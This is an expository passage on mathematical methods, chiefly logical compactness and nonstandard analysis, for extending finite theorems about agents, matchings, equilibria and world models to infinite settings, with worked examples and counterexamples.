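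The bets require goals with many steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals at the next step, its policy may reveal nothing about the size of the transition probabilities. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They note that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

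The proof uses finiteness to ensure that the agent can keep returning to s. In a finite communicating environment, some policy has a positive chance of reaching s within a fixed number of steps from every state, so repeated attempts succeed with probability 1. In an infinite environment, the agent might never return.

For example, suppose the states are the integers, and every action moves the agent right with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3. If it steps left from 0, it is certain to return. If it steps right, it returns with probability only 1/2. The probability of stepping right and returning is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as the probability of stepping left and returning. Among runs with many returns to 0, about half the steps from 0 go right, so an optimal agent's bets would lead us to estimate the probability of moving right as 1/2 instead of 2/3.

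If we put walls at −1,000 and 1,000, the agent always returns to 0 and the estimate approaches 2/3. The average time between visits to 0 is more than 10^300 steps, but this doesn't affect the result because the goals have no deadline. The infinite example shows that this method of extraction fails, but other goals might still reveal the right value. The original proof still works for countably many states if the agent can return to every state with probability 1. With real-valued states, an agent may never visit exactly the same state twice. The goals would then have to refer to regions, and the estimates would depend on where in a region the agent arrives.

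### Random choices, hidden states and continuous spaces

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible probability, so the bets may give no information when δ is 1/2 or more. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks like (log n)/n.

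The same result holds when the agent can't see the state, even if all states look alike to it. The goals refer to the true states, and an agent that acts at random eventually reaches every state of a finite communicating environment. The agent needs to know the probabilities only to choose its first action, and it can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know anything about the hidden states.

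Finiteness matters more when the agent cannot see the state. On an infinite three-dimensional grid, an agent that sees its position can walk back to its starting point, but one that moves to a random neighbouring point at each step returns with a probability of about 0.34.

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the bets. For fully observed environments, this average weights every combination of state, action and next state equally, so an infinite environment would need a different distribution. For partially observed environments, Nayebi uses goals about future observations. Different hidden processes can then lead to the same behaviour, so we can't generally recover the transition probabilities. We can still recover the agent's predictions, such as the probability of seeing a light after pressing two buttons.

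A single bet on whether the light will appear shows only whether the probability of the light is above 1/2. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the light and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for K different chances. If δ is now the average shortfall relative to the best choice, the mean squared error of the recovered predictions is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no shortfall, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. Nayebi's assumption of finite spaces is only a convenience, because the argument applies to each prediction separately and does not depend on the number of states.

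*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) addresses continuous states directly, but it uses Q-values, which contain more information than the agent's choices alone. A Q-value is the expected total reward from taking an action and then following the policy. Suppose transitions are deterministic and each goal is to come within a fixed distance of some point, which ends the episode. If there are goals all over the state space and slightly beyond its edges, any two states differ in value for at least one goal. An action's Q-values across all goals therefore identify the exact state it leads to.

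This proof replaces a finite list of states with a family of goals that distinguishes any two states. If the value function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, 2d + 1 suitable goals are enough for a d-dimensional space. The paper does not cover random transitions combined with general policies, so the continuous counterpart of the theorem by Richens and colleagues remains open.

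## Proof methods that carry finite theorems to infinite settings

Extending a finite theorem to an infinite setting usually means reworking its proof, and each framework needs different changes. Logical compactness and nonstandard analysis can sometimes avoid this work by deriving the infinite case from the finite theorem itself, regardless of how it was proved.

### Logical compactness

The compactness theorem for propositional logic concerns a set of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. The set may be infinite, but each condition mentions only finitely many variables. The theorem is that if every finite subset of the conditions is satisfied by some assignment of truth values, then a single assignment satisfies them all.

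The compactness theorem for propositional logic has a short proof when we can list the variables. We choose their values one at a time, keeping every finite selection of conditions satisfiable. One of the two values always works, because if "true" ruled out one finite selection and "false" ruled out another, the two selections together would already have been unsatisfiable. Once all the variables in a condition have values, the condition must hold, because it is still satisfiable. With uncountably many variables, the theorem needs a weak form of the axiom of choice.

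Gonczarowski, Kominers and Shorrer (2025), in *To infinity and beyond*, turn this theorem into a method for extending results in economics. It has two requirements:

1. Every problem, finite or infinite, has a description, which is a set of finite conditions that can all hold together exactly when the problem has a solution.
2. Every finite selection from the infinite problem's description also belongs to the description of some problem that has a solution.

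The problem in the second requirement is usually finite, so the finite theorem solves it. The infinite problem then has a solution by compactness.

Their first example is about a shopper who picks one good from each of many menus. A ranking of the goods explains the picks if the shopper always takes the highest-ranked good on the menu. No ranking explains picks that form a cycle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. If there are finitely many goods and no cycles, a ranking exists, because some good never loses to another and we can rank it first, remove it and repeat. With infinitely many goods, this procedure may have no starting point. Someone who picks the larger number from {n, n + 1} for every integer n creates no cycle, but every integer loses to the next one.

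The compactness proof has a variable for each ordered pair of goods, meaning "a ranks above b". The conditions are:

- a ranks above b if the shopper picked a from a menu that included b;
- of any two goods, one ranks above the other;
- no two goods each rank above the other;
- if a ranks above b and b ranks above c, then a ranks above c.

Any finite set of these conditions involves only finitely many goods. The picks contain no cycle among those goods, so the finite theorem gives a ranking of them that satisfies every condition in the set. By compactness, some assignment satisfies all the conditions at once, and that assignment is a ranking of all the goods.

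Gonczarowski and colleagues reuse this argument almost unchanged for shoppers who overlook some of the options, although the finite theorem for that case has a very different proof. They also use the method to show that a game with infinitely many players has a Nash equilibrium if each player has finitely many strategies and each player's payoff depends on finitely many neighbours. The club game, which has no Nash equilibrium, violates the second condition because each payoff depends on what every player does.

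### When no largest element exists

Every nonempty finite set of numbers has a largest element, but the set of positive integers doesn't, so this theorem can't meet both requirements. Suppose Lₙ means "n is the largest element". To require that a largest element exists, we would need the condition "L₁ or L₂ or …", which is infinitely long. If we leave it out, we can satisfy the other conditions by making every Lₙ false, and then there is no largest element.

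We could instead let Eₙ mean "the largest element is at least n". For the positive integers, the conditions are E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. Each is finite, and a large enough integer satisfies any finite selection of them. Compactness gives an assignment that makes them all true, but no integer fits that assignment. Gonczarowski and colleagues find the same problem in a game where the player who names the higher number wins. In both cases, the encoding needs an infinite condition to exclude infinite answers.

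Another example is dividing a dollar so that nobody envies anyone else and nothing is left over. N people can each take 1/N, but no such division exists for infinitely many people, just as the integers have no uniform distribution. Requiring the first n shares to add up to at most a dollar is a finite condition for each n, but requiring all the shares to add up to a dollar is not, because it depends on infinitely many shares at once.

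### Strict inequalities

A solution can still include real numbers if we can describe them by rounding. To find a utility function with values in [0, 1], we can use a variable for each statement of the form "the utility of x, rounded down to a multiple of 2^−n, is v". For each n there are finitely many possible values v, so the conditions are finite, and the rounded values converge to a utility. Weak inequalities still hold in the limit, but strict ones may not. For example, 2^−n is positive for every n, but its limit is 0.

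This difficulty affects Afriat's theorem about consumers. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if finitely many purchases at known prices satisfy a no-cycle condition, some concave utility function explains them and strictly increases when the amounts of all goods increase. Concave means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the weighted average of their utilities. Philip Reny showed in 2015 that for infinite data the function can always be quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture is at least as good as the worse of the two bundles, but not always concave.

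The difficult part of the compactness proof is the requirement that utility strictly increases. Gonczarowski and colleagues replace this requirement with fixed minimum gaps in utility between countably many pairs of bundles, chosen so that the gaps have a finite sum. Creating the gaps requires rescaling the utilities, which preserves quasiconcavity but can destroy concavity. No other proof could guarantee concavity, because there are infinite sets of purchases that no concave utility function explains.

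### Comparing one solution with another

The conditions describe one solution at a time, so they can't express a claim that compares all the solutions. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Gonczarowski, Kominers and Shorrer, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, illustrates this with stable matchings. Suppose doctors and hospitals rank each other, and each hospital has one post. A matching is stable if everyone accepts their partner and no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to what they have. Stable matchings exist in infinite markets if each participant has a first choice, a second choice and so on. In a finite market, every stable matching leaves the same participants unmatched, but Ravi Jagadeesan showed that this fails in infinite markets.

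In the following example, an infinite matching problem has two stable matchings, but each finite version has only one. For each positive integer n, doctor n accepts only hospitals n and n + 1, and prefers n + 1. Hospital n prefers doctor n to doctor n − 1. If every doctor n goes to hospital n, every hospital has its first choice, so the matching is stable. If every doctor n goes to hospital n + 1, every doctor has their first choice, so this matching is stable too, but hospital 1 has nobody. With only N doctors and N hospitals, the first matching is the only stable one, because doctor N must go to hospital N, which leaves hospital N − 1 for doctor N − 1, and so on down to 1.

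Uniqueness would carry over if every solution of the infinite problem, restricted to a finite part, solved that part. The second matching is a counterexample. If we keep only the first N doctors and hospitals, doctor N has no job, and doctor N and hospital N would both prefer to be matched with each other.

A theorem can hold in infinite settings even when its usual proof fails there. In finite markets, the stable matching that is best for the doctors gives no doctor a reason to misreport their preferences. The standard proofs use the claim about unmatched participants. Gonczarowski and colleagues instead reduce the theorem to the claim that if a doctor could get hospital h by lying, some stable matching under the true preferences gives that doctor h or better. They prove this existence claim by compactness, so the theorem also holds in infinite markets.

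### Nonstandard analysis

Theorems about integrals and expected values are awkward to express as true-or-false conditions. Nonstandard analysis keeps the language of the finite theorem and enlarges the number system instead. The larger system contains infinite integers, which exceed every ordinary integer, and infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. By the transfer principle, a first-order statement is true of ordinary objects exactly when its counterpart is true of their nonstandard versions. A hyperfinite set has N elements, where N can be an infinite integer, and every first-order theorem about finite sets also holds for it.

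For example, take a continuous function f on [0, 1] and the hyperfinite grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. By transfer, f reaches a maximum on the grid at some point p. Exactly one ordinary number c, the standard part of p, is infinitely close to p. Every ordinary number x in the interval is infinitely close to a grid point, where f is at most f(p). By continuity, f(x) is at most f(c), so f reaches its maximum on [0, 1] at c.

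The hyperfinite set {1, 2, …, N} also has a largest element. But that element is N, which has no standard part, so the argument gives no largest ordinary integer. Similarly, a uniform distribution on the grid gives each point the positive probability 1/(N + 1). Peter Loeb's construction converts this distribution into an ordinary, countably additive one, here length on [0, 1], under which each point has probability zero.

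### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2023), in *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, use this method for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. The agent faces a Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities and considers a set of models of them. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a probability distribution m over pairs of states and actions, together with a belief over the models, such that:

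1. every action the agent takes is optimal under its belief;
2. the belief gives positive probability only to the models that fit best;
3. the true transition probabilities leave m's distribution over states unchanged.

A model's fit is measured by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, with states and actions weighted by m. The agent's actions determine its data, the data determine which models fit best, and those models determine its actions. An equilibrium is therefore a fixed point, as in the games where Kakutani's theorem applies.

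In one example, an agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to save. When it is most eager to spend, its savings are about to be unusually productive, but all its models treat eagerness and productivity as unrelated. Because the agent saves least just before the most productive periods, it underestimates how much saving helps. When its eagerness to spend is average, it saves a fraction δβ of its wealth, where δ is its discount factor and β is its estimate of the effect of log savings on log future wealth. If δ = 0.9 and the true effect is 0.8, it should save 72%. If its estimate is 0.6, it saves 54%, and further data don't correct the estimate.

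Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo proved in 2021 that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions, under some regularity conditions. Anderson and colleagues extend this to infinite sets that meet the following conditions:

- The sets of states, actions and models are compact metric spaces.
- The transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action, and also with the model.
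- The payoff is continuous, and the agent discounts the future.
- Arbitrarily close to every model is one that never gives probability zero to an event that has positive probability in the true process.
- The ratio of true to modelled density is continuous wherever it is defined, and its largest values contribute little to the relevant averages.

The last condition has no counterpart in a finite process, where the relevant ratios are bounded. With continuous variables, the ratio can be unbounded even for two normal distributions if the true one has the larger variance.

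The proof replaces the states, actions and models with hyperfinite grids, so that each grid state stands for a tiny cell of ordinary states. By transfer, the finite theorem gives an equilibrium on the grids. Compactness ensures that every grid point has a standard part, so no probability is lost when the equilibrium is translated back to the original spaces. The proof then checks the three parts of the definition. The third part is preserved because the transition probabilities are continuous. For the second part, the translation can lower a model's divergence but not raise it, and it barely changes the divergence of the models in the fourth condition, so the best-fitting models still fit best. To prove optimality, the proof shows that the value of each state changes continuously with the agent's beliefs.

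Compactness of the state space matters even when the agent has only one action. Suppose each state is *a* times the previous one plus standard normal noise. If *a* = 0.9, the distribution of states converges to a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and an equilibrium exists. If *a* = 1, the distribution never settles, so no equilibrium exists. If we force this second process to stay between −*n* and *n*, an equilibrium exists for every *n*, but its probability is spread almost evenly over the interval, so the share in any fixed bounded region tends to zero as *n* grows.

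When the states form a space such as the real line, probability can escape to infinity, so Anderson and colleagues add a tightness condition to prevent this. They also need a condition on how well the models fit and, if payoffs are unbounded, limits on how fast the payoffs grow.

By a general theorem of logic, any result of this kind also has a proof without nonstandard numbers, though perhaps a long one. In this case, that proof would involve a sequence of finite processes that approximate the states, actions and models at the same time.

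### Algorithms and error bounds

Neither method provides an algorithm. Gale and Shapley's procedure finds a stable matching in a finite market, but for an infinite market the compactness proof shows only that one exists.

Sometimes no algorithm can compute a solution to the infinite problem. Suppose each computer program has a variable that must be true if the program halts and prints 1, and false if it halts and prints 0. We can satisfy any finite list of these requirements by setting each variable to match its program's output. But no program can compute an assignment that satisfies them all, because another program could look up its own value in that assignment and print the opposite.

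An error bound carries over to the infinite case if it is the same for every finite case and the conditions can express it. Nguyen and Vohra proved that in a finite market where some doctors apply as couples, small changes to the number of posts can guarantee a stable matching. Gonczarowski and colleagues extend this to infinite markets with the same limit on the changes. A limit that grew with the size of the market would not bound the changes in an infinite one. For Berk–Nash equilibria, how fast finite approximations converge is an open question. Anderson and colleagues note that knowing the rate would let us approximate an equilibrium by solving a large enough finite process.

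### Which agent foundations results have the right form

*Extensions of finite-dimensional results to infinite-dimensional results* (Wakker, 2010) gives a general result for expected utility theorems that derive utilities and probabilities from preferences over acts with finitely many outcomes. If such a theorem holds for finite sets of states, and the probabilities are unique and the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, it also holds for infinite sets. Any two divisions of the states into finitely many events share a finer finite division, so uniqueness ensures that an event appearing in both gets the same probability. This argument gives only finite additivity, because countable additivity involves infinitely many disjoint events and a finite division contains only finitely many.

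The other cases are inferred from the form of each theorem. Compactness already implies that acyclic causal models have solutions when each variable has finitely many values and finitely many parents.

Reflective oracles with finitely many outputs also seem to fit this pattern. Each requirement on the oracle involves only finitely many probabilities and is preserved under limits. To satisfy finitely many requirements, we can fix all the other probabilities arbitrarily and apply the finite-dimensional fixed-point theorem. A similar argument shows that an agent with finitely many actions and discounted, bounded rewards has an optimal policy, because finitely many choices determine the total reward to any desired accuracy.

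The procrastination paradox doesn't have the required form, because "Agent 1 presses the button, or agent 2 does, or agent 3 does, …" is an infinite condition, like the claim that a largest element exists. The theorem that capable agents have world models also relies on an infinite condition, that the agent eventually returns to each state. If the drifting random walk has walls at −N and N for an infinite integer N, it still returns to 0, but the average return time is infinite, so the guarantee doesn't cover any finite time span. The power-seeking theorem compares the sizes of sets of reward functions, and this comparison can't be expressed as conditions on a single solution.

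Conditional independence is hard to carry over to infinite settings with nonstandard analysis, because tiny shifts in the values of Z can make dependent variables independent given Z. On a hyperfinite grid these shifts can be infinitesimal, so they disappear when we translate back to the standard setting, and the dependence returns. Transfer alone therefore can't extend the theorem that d-separation implies conditional independence. Fritz and Klingler's categorical proof covers both finite and continuous values. For factored sets, Mayer's conjecture about finite approximations would need a notion of convergence that rules out such shifts.
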